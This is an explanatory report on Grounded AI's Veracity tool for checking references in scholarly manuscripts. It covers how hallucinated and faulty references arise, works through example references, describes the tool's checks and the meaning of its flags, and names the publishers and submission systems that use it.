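# Grounded AI's reference-checking tools and their use in scholarly publishing

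## What an invalid reference is, and what Grounded AI does

Grounded AI is a small British company whose product, Veracity, checks the references in scholarly manuscripts. The company became widely known in April 2026, when *Nature*'s news team used Veracity to look for references to publications that do not exist. Naddaf and Quill estimated from a sample of about 4,000 publications that more than 110,000 publications from 2025 contain at least one such reference (*The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, 2026). Most other public information about Veracity comes from Grounded AI or businesses that work with it.

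### References, metadata and DOIs

A reference is an entry in the list at the end of a paper, and a citation is the place in the text that points to it. (People in publishing often say "citation" for both.) The reference consists of metadata, the details that let a reader find the work: title, authors, journal, year, volume, pages. Many references also include a DOI, or digital object identifier, a permanent code that a publisher or preprint repository registers for a publication. Entering a DOI in a browser should open the publication's page. Readers can also use the DOI to look up the official metadata held by the agency that registered it. In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis wants papers to include these official records so that authors and publishers can easily check each reference.

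When a reference has no DOI, or a doubtful one, a checker has to search for its title or authors in a bibliographic database, a searchable index of publications such as Crossref, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar or PubMed. These indexes are very large but have gaps and mistakes. *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026), by the Dutch research group Data School, describes some of the practical difficulties. The group had to drop items that OpenAlex had wrongly classed as scholarly articles, and others whose PDFs were faulty or paywalled. It lost more articles when it ran the remaining PDFs through GROBID, a program that finds the reference list and splits each entry into fields. It then looked up DOIs in the 136,471 articles that remained.

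An invalid reference is a reference to a publication that does not appear to exist, whatever the cause. A failed search suggests that the publication does not exist, but the database may not have indexed it.

### How a language model writes a reference to nothing

A language model generates text by repeatedly adding a likely continuation to the text so far. References suit this process because they follow strict patterns and the model's training data contains millions of them. But unless the model works from a search result, the process doesn't check whether the resulting combination of author, title and journal exists.

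Naddaf and Quill print an AI-generated reference to an article that does not exist. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article on single-session interventions for mental health, in volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. Schleider has published on such interventions for teenagers, and Abel and Weisz have published with Schleider. The volume fits the year, and the page range fits the volume. The DOI leads nowhere, but it begins like other DOIs from that journal. Each part of the reference is a good guess given the parts before it.

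A language model can also corrupt a reference that was originally correct. Authors in a hurry may ask a chatbot to format their reference list and not notice that it has reworded titles, changed DOIs or added entries. Google Scholar alerted Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. One of the dental paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that the entry was "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion". The term "hallucinated reference" properly covers only invalid references that a language model produced, and without such an admission an outsider can seldom prove that one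 did.

How often models do this depends heavily on the task. In a 2025 experiment described by Naddaf and Quill, Linardon and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write six literature reviews on three mental-health disorders. Nearly 20% of the 176 references were fabricated, and 45% of the rest contained errors, often a wrong or invalid DOI, so fewer than half were both real and correctly written. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a framework paper on AI hallucination, cites Volk and colleagues (2025) for a much lower rate, 0.6%, when ChatGPT answered questions on scientific topics with a broad consensus, though it calls this evidence "episodic". GPT-4o is now old, and neither figure should be applied to current models.

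Software can largely prevent a model from inventing references. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes a design in which the model writes only an identification code after each claim. A separate program confirms that the code belongs to a document the system retrieved, then replaces it with the full reference from the database. Because the model never writes titles or authors' names, it cannot get them wrong, but it can still misreport what a document says.

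### Five faulty references

Nick Morley, a co-founder of Grounded AI, has collected examples of invalid references from the published literature. In *The fake citation landscape*, he describes the range from real to fake as "a blurry continuum". The five examples below come from papers on the websites of five large publishers: Springer, Elsevier, Wiley, Taylor & Francis and Sage. Morley says Veracity found all of them automatically. He chose them to illustrate types of error, so they don't show how common each type is.

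One reference cites a paper that does not exist, "Momentum-space topology in materials", and credits it to T. Holder and others in *Nature Communications*, volume 12, 2021. The journal has no paper of this title, and a wider web search turns up nothing close. A Tobias Holder has published in that journal on related topics. Morley argues that a specialist would find the combination of author, topic and journal entirely plausible and would probably not notice the problem.

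A reference to Zhang and four co-authors describes a 2020 article in *Cancer Cytopathology* about thyroid nodules that look suspicious on ultrasound. It has a volume, an issue, page numbers and a working DOI, but the DOI leads to a completely different article, and the one described does not seem to exist.

A reference can cite a real paper but give an invalid DOI. In one example, the cited paper is a trial of LED light for tooth sensitivity after bleaching, which Miranda and colleagues published in *Clinical Oral Investigations* in 2022. Morley says the invalid DOI could have come from a language model, software that misread the text, or a typing error. DOIs can also go out of date when content changes owners.

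**Some references name a real paper but the wrong authors.** A 2017 article in *Diabetes* on growing human beige fat cells from stem cells is by Guénantin, Briand, Capel and others, but one reference credits it to Gofflot, Chartoire and Vasseur. Those three are real scientists who published together, in that order, in a 2007 *Cell* paper on gene expression in the brain. The error gives credit to the wrong researchers. Morley says such mistakes can also keep indexes such as Web of Science and Scopus from matching a reference to the cited work, which lowers the citation counts of its authors and journal.

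One reference cites a real paper but names the wrong journal. Kramer and Boelk's article on conflict in families with a relative in hospice care appeared in the *Journal of Pain and Symptom Management*, but the reference places it in a journal of social work in palliative care. A person working from memory could easily make the same mistake.

Only the Holder and Zhang references are strictly invalid; the other three describe real publications inaccurately. Grounded AI's terms blur this distinction a little. Joe Shockman, its chief executive, uses "Frankenstein" citation for a reference stitched together from genuine fragments that is "not actually a reference to a real thing". A more neutral term is chimeric reference, and the Schleider example is a clear case. Morley also includes the Gofflot reference among "Franken-references", although the paper exists. An editor would want to treat the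 two differently, because a wrong author list needs correcting, while a missing paper raises the question of what the author actually read.

### Why a working DOI settles little

An obvious remedy would be to require a DOI for every reference and reject any that fails. Morley's examples show how well that rule would work.

| Reference | DOI as printed | Does the work exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | None | No trace of it |
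| Zhang | Works, but leads to another article | No trace of it |
| Miranda | Dead | Yes |
| Gofflot | Present, and Morley reports no fault in it | Yes, by other authors |
| Kramer | None | Yes, in another journal |

The rule would accept Zhang, which is invalid, and reject Miranda, which is real. Morley concludes that a valid DOI is "necessary" but "not sufficient". It is clearly not sufficient, but it is necessary only if every field of the reference must be correct, because the Miranda paper exists whether or not the DOI is valid. A strict requirement would also unfairly reject many sound works, especially older articles and books, that never received a DOI.

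A DOI is much more useful for looking up a publication. A checker can fetch the metadata registered under the DOI and compare it with the reference, field by field. The Zhang reference fails at once because the titles have nothing in common, and the Gofflot reference fails because the authors don't match. When the DOI doesn't resolve, as with the Miranda reference, a title search can still find the paper and supply the right one. The comparison has to allow some differences, because journals abbreviate names and order the fields in different ways, and a program that requires identical text will flag many valid references.

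### Existence, description and support

All five examples concern whether the cited work exists and whether the reference describes it correctly. A checker can answer both questions from metadata alone, but it needs more than metadata to tell whether the work supports the claim it is cited for. A reference can be correct in every field even when the sentence citing it contradicts what the authors found.

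FirstPrinciples, a research organisation that has built its own checking system, checks for these problems separately for this reason. Its system first tests whether each reference leads to a real work. If it does, the system retrieves the abstract, plus longer passages if needed, and decides whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or offers too little evidence either way. If a work cannot be found, the error arose when the author or the model put the reference together. If the work exists but does not back the claim, somebody misread or misused it. Tay's design has the same limit, because it almost eliminates invented references but does not address misreported sources.

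The third question is also much harder to automate. A program needs access to the source's text, which may be behind a paywall, and it has to judge meaning, on which two careful readers can disagree. Grounded AI offers checks for all three. The September 2026 announcement of its partnership with Silverchair, the company behind the ScholarOne submission system, lists metadata checking separately from what it calls contextual claim analysis. Hansen (2026) writes in *Grounded AI Partners with Silverchair to Bring Veracity’s Citation Analysis* that this analysis evaluates whether sources "accurately support the surrounding claims". SciFlow (2026), another partner and a writing platform for academics, describes the same product more modestly, promising signals where citations "may not clearly support" a claim.

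### What is old and what is new

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Naddaf and Quill that inaccurate references were common before generative AI. Authors misspelled names, got years, journal titles and DOIs wrong, and described findings in ways the cited work did not support. Miranda and Kramer could both be examples of these older errors. Hosseini sees fabricated references, which cite works that nobody wrote, as the new problem.

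There is some evidence that hallucinated references have suddenly become more common. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, in an analysis that Naddaf and Quill summarise, examined nearly 18,000 papers accepted by three computer-science conferences. The share with at least one potentially hallucinated reference rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025. Some of these references may not be hallucinated, and other fields may look different because computer scientists took up language models early. Still, ordinary carelessness seems unlikely to explain an almost ninefold increase in a year.

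Morley also says that the faults his team saw in 2025 differ from those it found before language models spread, which suggests that AI is a leading cause. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on the company's own comparison. It also works better for a large collection of papers than for any single reference, because a person or a model could make the same mistake, such as giving the wrong journal name. Kathryn Weber-Boer of the research-analytics company Digital Science cautions that human and machine errors often overlap.

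### The company

Shockman, Morley and Konrad Rzezniczak founded Grounded AI. Shockman lives in Oregon, Morley runs the product side and also goes by the title "Chief Citation Checker", and Rzezniczak is the chief technology officer.

The founders originally had something broader in mind than reference lists. Northern Data Group's *Meet the startups*, an undated profile, presents Veracity as a proof of concept that stands between an AI system and its user and checks the facts in the output. The company planned to begin with science and law, where facts and citations carry particular weight, and to offer the service more widely later. Northern Data Group, a computing company, had given it a place in an accelerator programme that supplied computing power. (An unrelated open-source fact-checker, the subject of *Veracity* (2025), has the same name.)

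By the end of 2024, the company was trying to win publishers as customers. Phill Jones, a consultant, saw Veracity that December at a London innovation fair run by the STM Association, a trade body for academic publishers. Writing in The Scholarly Kitchen, he grouped it with tools that support reviewers and editors directly. The market was promising but already crowded. Many publishers had set up research-integrity offices in the previous two years, and several of their specialists told Jones that they had gone from having too few tools to having too many. Some had switched off indicators because they did not know how to interpret them.

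Grounded AI also worked with the physics publisher IOP Publishing and the software company Hum on a project that led to Alchemist Review, an AI assistant for editors, according to Information Today Europe's *IOP Publishing Explores Expanded Use of Alchemist Review for Editorial Workflows*. When a submission system called eWorkflow adopted Veracity in May 2025, Grounded AI's description of itself no longer mentioned law. The announcement, ALPSP's *eWorkflow partners with Grounded AI to integrate Veracity* (2025), gives its purpose as verifying citations in peer-reviewed publishing. The Silverchair announcement of September 2026 uses a slightly wider phrase, "research integrity technology".

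Grounded AI's finances are mostly private. CorpSignals' *Grounded Ai Limited*, a third-party copy of British company-register data, gives an incorporation date of 10 June 2022 and an address in a Stevenage business park. It lists one employee, £19,480 in current assets, three directors, and three owners who each hold more than 25%. One owner lives in the United States and two in the United Kingdom, which fits the three founders, though the page gives no names. CorpSignals warns that its figures are rounded and may be inaccurate, and the newest accounts it lists end in June 2025, before the *Nature* feature and the Silverchair partnership. Grounded AI does not appear to have announced any funding round, and its revenue is not public. The closest available measure of its business is the number of academic publishers and software vendors using Veracity, which Knowledgespeak put at eleven when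 the Beilstein-Institut, a German research foundation, became a partner.

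## What Veracity checks in a manuscript, step by step

Grounded AI does not appear to have published a technical account of Veracity. Naddaf and Quill, who worked with the company, give the best description of how the tool handles a reference. For what an editor sees, the best source is the help pages of Hum, which launched Alchemist Review with Grounded AI's citation checks built in. Those pages describe Hum's own dashboard, so Veracity's results may look different in other products. Announcements by other partners add some detail.

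### Reading the reference list

The software first has to find the reference list and split each entry into authors, title, journal and so on. Mistakes at this stage can look like the author's, as when a program takes the end of a title for the journal's name or loses part of a DOI at a line break. Hum says in its *Alchemist Review FAQ* that its system copes with "noisy" PDFs, such as proofs with attachments, but that missing or altered content can affect the results.

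Naddaf and Quill found that Veracity flagged some genuine references because of their formatting. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research-integrity director, told Retraction Watch, a news site about retractions, that simple tools flag sound references because authors write references in many ways and often leave out the DOI. The *Nature* analysis used published papers, with reference lists from Crossref. Manuscripts that haven't been copy-edited are probably harder for Veracity to read.

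### Searching for a match

Veracity then searches scholarly databases and the web for an exact match to the cited work or, failing that, the closest one it can find. A close match gives the editor something to compare with the reference. If Veracity accepted only exact matches, every typing error would produce a "not found" and the editor would have to search again. For the Gofflot reference in Morley's collection, a title search would find the real paper on beige fat cells and show that other people wrote it.

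Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science told Naddaf and Quill that large databases may not index items they cannot verify, and that their metadata may differ from what the publisher's website shows. She added that automated tools have trouble identifying a cited paper when the reference has no DOI. Searching the web as well should fill some of these gaps, particularly for reports and older books. But a search for an invented work can also turn up other papers that cite it, and those citations are not evidence that the work exists.

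### Comparing the fields

Once Veracity finds a candidate record, it compares the reference with it. Hansen's announcement of the Silverchair partnership lists DOIs, publication dates, authors and journal names among the fields Veracity verifies. Naddaf and Quill describe both major and minor issues. Major issues include a mismatched title or DOI, missing authors and an incorrect journal. They do not list the minor ones, though a wrong page number would probably be one.

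Under this scheme, the Miranda, Gofflot and Kramer references would probably all have major issues, although all three papers exist. A major issue is therefore a serious difference between the reference and the record, and does not mean that the author or a chatbot invented the work.

### Why a missing paper in a well-indexed journal is worse

In the *Nature* analysis, Grounded AI also marked a reference as especially problematic if Veracity could not find the cited paper even though it should have been easy to find, for instance because scholarly databases index its journal. The Holder reference fits this description well, since *Nature Communications* is among the easiest journals to search.

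A hypothetical example shows why the rule makes sense. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 references cite papers that do not exist, and that a search never finds a match for those. If the database covers 98% of the real papers, the search will also fail to match 198 of the other 9,900 references. About a third of the unmatched references (100 of 298) are then fake, so a failed search is strong evidence that a paper does not exist. If the database covers only 30% of the real papers, the search will fail to match 6,930 of the real references. Only 1.4% of the unmatched references (100 of 7,030) are then fake, so a failed search is almost worthless as evidence.

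The rule protects authors who cite small journals or journals in languages other than English, which databases often cover poorly. But an invented article also gets a milder grade if the reference places it in an obscure journal. A list of indexed journals is not enough to apply the rule properly, because a database may cover a journal only from a certain year or miss some of its issues. Grounded AI has not explained how it decides that a paper should be easy to find.

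### The list of checks

In one version of its *Alchemist Review FAQ*, Hum says six checks run through Grounded AI but lists only five: source validity, relevance to the manuscript, editorial notices, self-citation, and whether the text cites each listed work. Another version lists three: source and metadata validity, editorial notices, and DOI validation. Neither version is dated, but the one with three checks is probably later, because it explains how "new" labels for a manuscript's fit with a journal relate to the previous numeric scores. That version does not name Grounded AI as the supplier.

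Hum does not explain the missing sixth check. It may have been DOI validation, which is a separate item in Hum's *Alchemist Review*, a glossary of the dashboard. It is also unclear whether Hum dropped the relevance, self-citation and in-text citation checks or just shortened the list. The three-check version still describes how self-citation flags work and gives questionable relevance and missing in-text citations as examples of problems the system reports.

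**Source validity** is the search and comparison described above. The other checks deal mostly with references to real works.

The relevance check compares the topic of the cited work with that of the manuscript. Eggleton, who heads peer review and research integrity at IOP Publishing, explains in *Citation manipulation is on the rise. Here's how we're tackling it* (2026) that paper mills sell packages of 10, 25 or 50 citations to researchers who want to look more influential. These businesses, which produce fraudulent papers, can place the citations in their own articles or have dishonest editors and reviewers insert them elsewhere. The cited papers may be real, so a check for existence would not reveal the manipulation, but a mismatch in topic might. Eggleton warns, however, that a reference that looks irrelevant may point to a related method or a similar application, or may have a misleading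 title.

The check for editorial notices looks for retractions. Hum says its system currently detects formal retractions, which suggests that it would miss a correction or an expression of concern, a journal's public warning that a paper may be unreliable. Hansen says Veracity uses "real-time retraction databases", but the announcement does not name them. Hum's dashboard puts retracted papers and authors with earlier retractions under the same heading. They deserve different treatment, because a retracted paper is normally a bad source, but an author with an earlier retraction can easily have written a sound paper. Some authors also cite a retracted paper to discuss its retraction, and the paper's status alone does not show that.

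For self-citation, the software checks whether any of the manuscript's authors also wrote each cited work. A cited paper written by two of them appears only once in the filtered results. Hum says the software compares the manuscript with published papers that have a similar number of references and flags it when its level of self-citation is higher than in most of them. As described, this controls for the length of the reference list but not for the field. Eggleton points out that people in small specialisms naturally cite themselves a lot, because few others work on the subject. An editor in such a field should expect more of these flags.

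The in-text citation check looks for entries in the reference list that the paper never cites in its body. These are often harmless leftovers from an earlier draft, though an author could also pad a list this way. Hum does not describe a check for in-text citations that have no entry in the list.

Neither version of the FAQ lists a check on whether the source supports the claim. Other descriptions of Veracity include one, so Hum may not use everything that Grounded AI offers.

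### Red, yellow and grey

Both versions of Hum's FAQ explain the same three colours.

| Colour | Hum's label | Examples given |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Critical | Missing DOI, invalid reference, known retraction |
| Yellow | Low | Questionable relevance, weak source reliability |
| Grey | Neutral | Self-citation, missing in-text citation |

Red-flagging a missing DOI is odd, because a literal reading would put a sound 1960s monograph that never had one in the same category as an invented paper. A history manuscript could get dozens of red flags this way. Hum may mean only cases where a DOI should exist, but the page does not make this clear. An editor should open each red flag before drawing conclusions from the total.

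In the glossary, Hum describes filters that sort issues into Critical, Minor and Pass, while the list of manuscripts shows counts of red, yellow and grey references. Minor presumably corresponds to yellow, but Pass does not quite match grey, which Hum describes as "not inherently problematic but worth review". These labels also differ from the major and minor issues in the *Nature* analysis, and there is no public document mapping one scale to the other.

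An editor who opens a manuscript sees a table whose entries each link to the full reference and to the places in the text that cite it. Other panels show the share of self-citations, how often the paper cites each journal, and the ages of the cited works, with filters for the last 5, 10 or 25 years. The later FAQ also mentions an overall Reference Summary. Hum says this accounts for the flags, the total number of references and the context of the manuscript, so it may differ from the severity of any single check.

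In both versions, Hum declines to detect AI-written text because current detectors are unreliable, and instead offers hallucinated references as "a strong indicator of AI misuse". In the later version, it is also more careful about what a flag means, adding that a reference the system cannot verify "is not automatically fabricated" and that even the Integrity Risk label is not a finding of misconduct. Grounded AI's other partners are similarly careful. In Knowledgespeak's *Beilstein partners with GroundedAI to strengthen citation verification*, Beilstein's scientific director, Wendy Patterson, describes Veracity as a "semi-automated" layer of quality control.

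### The Schleider reference, field by field

The invented article attributed to Schleider, Abel and Weisz shows how much Veracity's checks depend on the search. Veracity's output for this reference is not public, so the table is based on the details that Naddaf and Quill give.

| Field | As printed | What a check would find |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Schleider, Abel and Weisz | Real researchers; the second and third have published with the first |
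| Title | "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions" | No such article, but the authors have used some of these words in other titles |
| Journal | *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* | A real journal that databases index |
| Year and volume | 2022, volume 18 | Consistent with each other |
| Pages | 351–378 | Plausible for the volume |
| DOI | Begins 10.1146/annurev-clinpsy | The right form for the journal, but it leads nowhere |

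A program that checked each field separately would find little wrong. The DOI would pass a format check and fail only when looked up. A search for the title would find no exact match, and the closest result might well be a real paper by Schleider on single-session interventions.

Veracity's next step would depend on how similar two records must be for it to treat them as the same work. With a loose threshold, it might match the reference to the real paper and report that the title, journal and DOI are wrong. With a strict one, it would report that the article is missing from an indexed journal, which is the especially problematic case. Both results would alert the editor, but the first would make an invented reference look like a badly written one, and the author could "correct" it by substituting a paper they had never read.

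Most of the remaining checks would not catch this reference. It would look entirely relevant in a review of mental-health treatments. The retraction check would find nothing because no journal published the article. The in-text check would pass if the model had also written the sentence that cites the reference. The self-citation check would matter only if one of the three named researchers had written the manuscript. The claim could not be checked against the article because there is no text to compare it with.

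### How far a claim-support check can go

Grounded AI's partners have described this check more cautiously over time, though not consistently. When Alchemist Review launched, Hum said the citation validation "ensures citations are contextually accurate, authoritative, and relevant". In *Spotlight on*, Hum's marketing director, Simis (2025), told editors they would no longer have to wonder whether a crucial study says what the authors claim. SciFlow's wording in March 2026 was more modest, but Hansen's in September was strong again. In these descriptions, none of them explains what text the software reads.

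What the software can check depends on how much of the cited paper it can read. The title of the Miranda paper is enough to confirm that somebody ran a randomised trial of LED light for sensitivity after tooth bleaching. The abstract would normally be enough to check a sentence about the trial's main result. A sentence about side effects in a few patients, or about how the researchers handled dropouts, would probably need the full paper. If a paywall blocks the abstract too, the software can do little more than compare topics, which the relevance check already does.

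A claim should not count against an author just because the cited paper's abstract doesn't mention it. Abstracts leave out most of a paper, and writers often cite a work for its method or for a remark in the discussion. An abstract can also overstate the results, so a program that read only the abstract could approve a claim that the data do not support.

A sensible system therefore needs a verdict for cases it cannot decide. The FirstPrinciples checker, which Sadeghi and Khajavi call CiteVerify in *Lab Notes*, has one. Better models will not remove the need for it. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that AI agents are getting better at checking legal citations but are still limited by lack of access to sources.

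Veracity may have something comparable. Hansen lists "source accessibility auditing", which highlights sources that are hard to verify and anomalies in paywalled references, and SciFlow mentions alerts for sources that editors or reviewers may struggle to check. An editor who saw such an alert would know to obtain the paper and read the relevant passage. Neither company says whether Veracity withholds its verdict on the claim in such cases or gives one based on the abstract. It is also unclear whether Grounded AI has agreements with publishers to read paywalled articles.

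### What Grounded AI has not disclosed

Grounded AI has not publicly named the models behind Veracity. Descriptions of related work mention two other models that readers could easily mistake for Veracity's. Hum uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash for the chat assistant in Alchemist Review, a separate feature. Morley (2026), in *Large scale hallucinated citation problem in published literature*, says that Grounded AI generated 20,000 papers through ChatGPT's programming interface to learn which citation errors are typical of AI. That work fed into a risk score for whole papers in the *Nature* analysis, and it does not show what Veracity uses to check a manuscript. Looking up a DOI or comparing two years needs no language model, but judging whether a source supports a sentence almost certainly does, and that model can make mistakes.

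Grounded AI has not said how closely a title must match, how many authors can be missing before the difference counts as major, or how it measures relevance. The closest to a published threshold is Hum's statement that it flags self-citation above the level of "most comparable papers", which gives no number. Grounded AI has also not named the databases that Veracity searches. SciFlow advertised a webinar with a live demonstration in March 2026, and publishers running pilots may know details that are not in the public documents.

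Grounded AI does not appear to have published error rates for Veracity. Its team told Naddaf and Quill that some flags are wrong and that it was still improving the tool. The manual check for *Nature* can't be used to estimate the error rates, because it covered only the 100 most suspicious-looking publications and counted publications instead of individual references. An editor therefore cannot tell from public information how many of Veracity's flags in an ordinary manuscript will be false, or how many invalid references it will miss.

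## Where the check sits in publishing, and who uses it

A publisher can check references at several points between the first draft and the published paper. An early check leaves time to fix mistakes, but the reference list may still change, while a late check covers the final list after editors and reviewers have done most of their work. Grounded AI has a partner or customer at nearly every point. Most publishers reach its checks through another company's software, so it is hard to tell who uses Veracity.

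### While the author is writing

A doubtful reference is easiest for the author to resolve, since they may still have the paper open or remember that a chatbot suggested it. Authors also have a strong reason to check before they submit. IOP Publishing usually rejects a manuscript if it finds references to non-existent sources during submission, according to its policy page *Generative AI Tools*. The policy lets authors use AI to check references but still requires them to compare every source with the original, so a clean report from Veracity would not be enough.

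The writing platform SciFlow is the only announced route to Veracity at this stage. In March 2026 SciFlow and Grounded AI said they would build the checks into SciFlow's writing and publishing software during the year. Two pilot customers, the Max Planck Society and the Helmholtz Association, are working with them to make the result fit research institutions' rules. The companies did not say in the announcement that researchers at either organisation were already using Veracity, and SciFlow does not appear to have announced a launch since.

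A check at this stage reaches only people who write in SciFlow, and they can presumably ignore the warnings. An author could also swap one unread reference for another until the flags stop. The journal would then receive a list that passes the check, but this would be little evidence that the author had read the references. The journal also couldn't tell whether the author changed the list after the last check, so it would probably want to run its own check.

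### At submission

Submission is the first point where a journal can check every manuscript, including those from authors who would never check their own. Grounded AI's customers seem to use Veracity mostly at this stage. Knowledgespeak reports that they verify submissions "at the point of entry".

The Beilstein-Institut, which publishes open-access journals in chemistry and nanotechnology, is the clearest case of a publisher dealing directly with Grounded AI. It planned to integrate Veracity into its editorial processes. It is unclear from Knowledgespeak's undated summary of the announcement whether every manuscript goes through the check.

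Other journals get Veracity because their submission system includes it. eWorkflow, a system built around AI, adopted it in May 2025. According to the announcement, carried by the publishers' association ALPSP (2025), all manuscripts submitted through eWorkflow "will now be screened using Veracity". A journal on that system would not have to choose or integrate a reference checker itself. The announcement does not give the number of journals that use eWorkflow, and neither company appears to have reported what the screening found.

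The drawback of checking everything is that somebody has to read all the flags. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts a year with 40 references each. If a tool wrongly flags 2% of the 40,000 references, the journal gets 800 false positives. At five minutes each, staff would spend about 67 hours a year clearing sound references, on top of the time they spend on real problems. Veracity's false-positive rate is not public, so a publisher would need to measure it on its own manuscripts before budgeting for the work.

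### Before the paper goes to reviewers

The software can run at submission even if nobody reads the results until later. Many journals reject a large share of manuscripts without review because they are out of scope or plainly weak. If the hypothetical journal rejected 600 of its 1,000 manuscripts for these reasons and looked at the flags only for the other 400, clearing the 320 false positives would take about 27 hours. But the editors would then make their first decisions without seeing the flags, and a reference list full of papers that can't be found is a good reason to look harder at the rest of a manuscript.

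Silverchair and Grounded AI announced on 29 September 2026 that Veracity's results would appear among the existing integrity checks in ScholarOne. Editors would see them before assigning reviewers, without opening a separate product. Hansen describes the integration sometimes in the present tense and sometimes in the future, so the announcement alone does not establish that it was already working. Neither company appears to have named a journal that uses it.

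Eggleton wrote in July 2026 that IOP Publishing had introduced checks for hallucinated references at submission, and that these checks still rely on people to verify the results.

### Revision and the last check before publication

Bad references can enter a manuscript after it passes the check at submission. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The latest crisis* (2024) cites librarian Lisa Hinchliffe's point that authors may add AI-generated text during revision or even after acceptance. Reviewers of a revised paper may read only the parts they asked the author to change. The same article mentions authors who exploited this gap in review by adding hundreds of citations to raise their metrics.

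Reviewers can introduce fabricated references too. Eggleton writes in *Peer review beyond trust* that IOP Publishing now sees reviewers who use language models to write their reports and recommend references that do not exist. An author who wants the paper accepted may add such a reference without looking it up. A check run only on the original submission would miss it.

Running the check again on each revision is an obvious remedy, and at least one product now does this. In November 2026 Hum connected Alchemist Review to Editorial Manager, a widely used submission system made by Aries Systems. According to the Society for Scholarly Publishing's *Aries Systems and Hum Partner to Bring Manuscript Intelligence into Editorial Workflows* (2026), Editorial Manager sends the files for analysis at submission and at revision. The analysis covers retracted, unresolved and possibly fabricated references.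 Showing editors only the references added since the last version should be possible and would save a lot of rereading, but the announcement does not mention this.

A check just before publication covers everything the author, reviewers and copy-editor have added. It especially suits conference proceedings, because conference organisers often handle the reviewing and the publisher receives papers of very uneven quality. AIP Publishing (2026) announced in June that it would use Alchemist Review to find papers with critical problems before they are published in AIP Conference Proceedings, a series with more than 100,000 articles in over 1,700 volumes. An editor who finds an invented reference at this point faces an awkward choice, because the conference has already accepted the paper and rejecting it wastes the reviewers' work.

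Checking references before publication is better than waiting until afterwards, when fabricated ones may go uncorrected. Topaz and colleagues found 2,810 biomedical papers with fabricated references, and publishers had taken no action on over 98% of them as of February 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. Some of those papers were very new, and the publishers may not have known about the references. A query to the author before publication is also far less work than a later correction or retraction.

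### Alchemist Review

Most of the publishers known to use Grounded AI's checks get them through Alchemist Review, Hum's assistant for journal editors. Hum supplies the analysis of the manuscript, including its main claims, methods, statistics and novelty. Grounded AI supplied the evaluation of references when the product launched.

Hum's launch announcement is undated, but on 25 March Silverchair (2025) called the product "recently launched". The original project with IOP Publishing also involved its partners in Purpose-Led Publishing, a coalition that includes AIP Publishing and the American Physical Society. That probably explains why physics publishers are prominent among the early users. Ann Michael of AIP Publishing said that working with Hum and Grounded AI let the publisher test applications faster than it could have alone.

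Some accounts say that IOP Publishing uses Grounded AI's tool and others that it uses Alchemist Review, but these appear to be the same deployment. Eggleton describes Alchemist Review as a product developed in collaboration with Hum and Grounded AI, and says the publisher uses it to check for hallucinated references. There is no public sign of a separate Veracity installation at IOP Publishing.

It is less clear whether every current version of Alchemist Review still relies on Grounded AI. The announcements about IEEE, Oxford University Press and the American Society for Microbiology all name the company as the source of the citation checks, but the June 2026 announcement about AIP Conference Proceedings and the November 2026 one about Editorial Manager do not. Press releases often leave out suppliers, and Eggleton still named Grounded AI in 2026, so the omission is weak evidence of a change.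 A publisher that specifically wants Veracity should still ask Hum which software checks the references. This matters more now that ScholarOne journals can get reference checks through Alchemist Review or directly from Grounded AI, because a journal could pay twice for much the same check.

### From the submission system to the editor's screen

Hum's help pages give the best account of daily practice. After the author submits the manuscript as usual, an automated process that runs every hour collects it from ScholarOne, EJP or another submission system. The results of all the AI analyses, including the reference checks, are typically ready within 24 hours. That is fast enough for a journal that takes a week to choose reviewers, but an editor who rejects unsuitable papers on the day they arrive may well decide before the results appear.

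The editor reads the results in Hum's own dashboard, which is separate from the submission system. At the time of the FAQ, editors could not mark a manuscript as reviewed or add notes in the dashboard, and had to record their decisions in the submission system. A busy editor can easily forget to open a second website, and the newer integrations are meant to remove that step. Editorial Manager, for example, receives a short summary of the results and a link to the full assessment.

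The FAQ refers to a "random sample" of manuscripts. A publisher that wants a suspicious paper outside the sample analyzed must arrange this with Hum, which may run such requests weekly. Random sampling suits a pilot because it shows how the tool performs on ordinary manuscripts, but it gives a journal little protection. If the sample covers a tenth of submissions, nine in ten invalid references will pass unchecked. The FAQ does not specify which customers use a sample or how large it is, so a publisher listed as a user may not have all its manuscripts checked.

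The results are mainly for editors. According to the launch announcement, the product also helps reviewers, but in September 2025 Simis described direct support for reviewers as a long-term aim. The FAQ mentions no access for authors, who would presumably learn of a flag only if the editor asked about it. This protects authors from many automated accusations, but they may never learn about a harmless error that the editor ignored.

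Grounded AI hears from users. Hum says it generally interviews a user from each customer every two months (its word is "bi-monthly", which could also mean twice a month), with one person from Grounded AI present. Users can also give individual results a thumbs up or down. These ratings could help show how often editors disagree with a flag, but Hum has not published them. The FAQ does not explain how much of each manuscript goes to Grounded AI. A publisher with strict confidentiality rules should ask, because checking whether a source supports a claim requires at least the sentences around the citation.

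### Named users

The table separates pilots from announced integrations and routine use. Use counts as "routine" if the user or supplier says the check is part of normal work, even if no one outside has confirmed how many manuscripts go through it.

| User | Route | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOP Publishing | Alchemist Review | December 2025, July 2026 | Routine at submission; agreement covers most of its own journals |
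| AIP Publishing | Alchemist Review | September 2025, June 2026 | Early adopter; extension to conference proceedings announced |
| American Physical Society | Alchemist Review | September 2025 | Early adopter; extent unknown |
| Oxford University Press | Alchemist Review | Undated; early adopter by September 2025 | Pilot on limited journal content |
| IEEE | Alchemist Review | By early October 2025 | Pilot |
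| American Society for Microbiology | Alchemist Review, through ChronosHub | Undated | Pilot announced for two journals |
| Beilstein-Institut | Direct | Undated | Integration announced |
| eWorkflow | Submission system | May 2025 | Routine for all manuscripts, according to the announcement |
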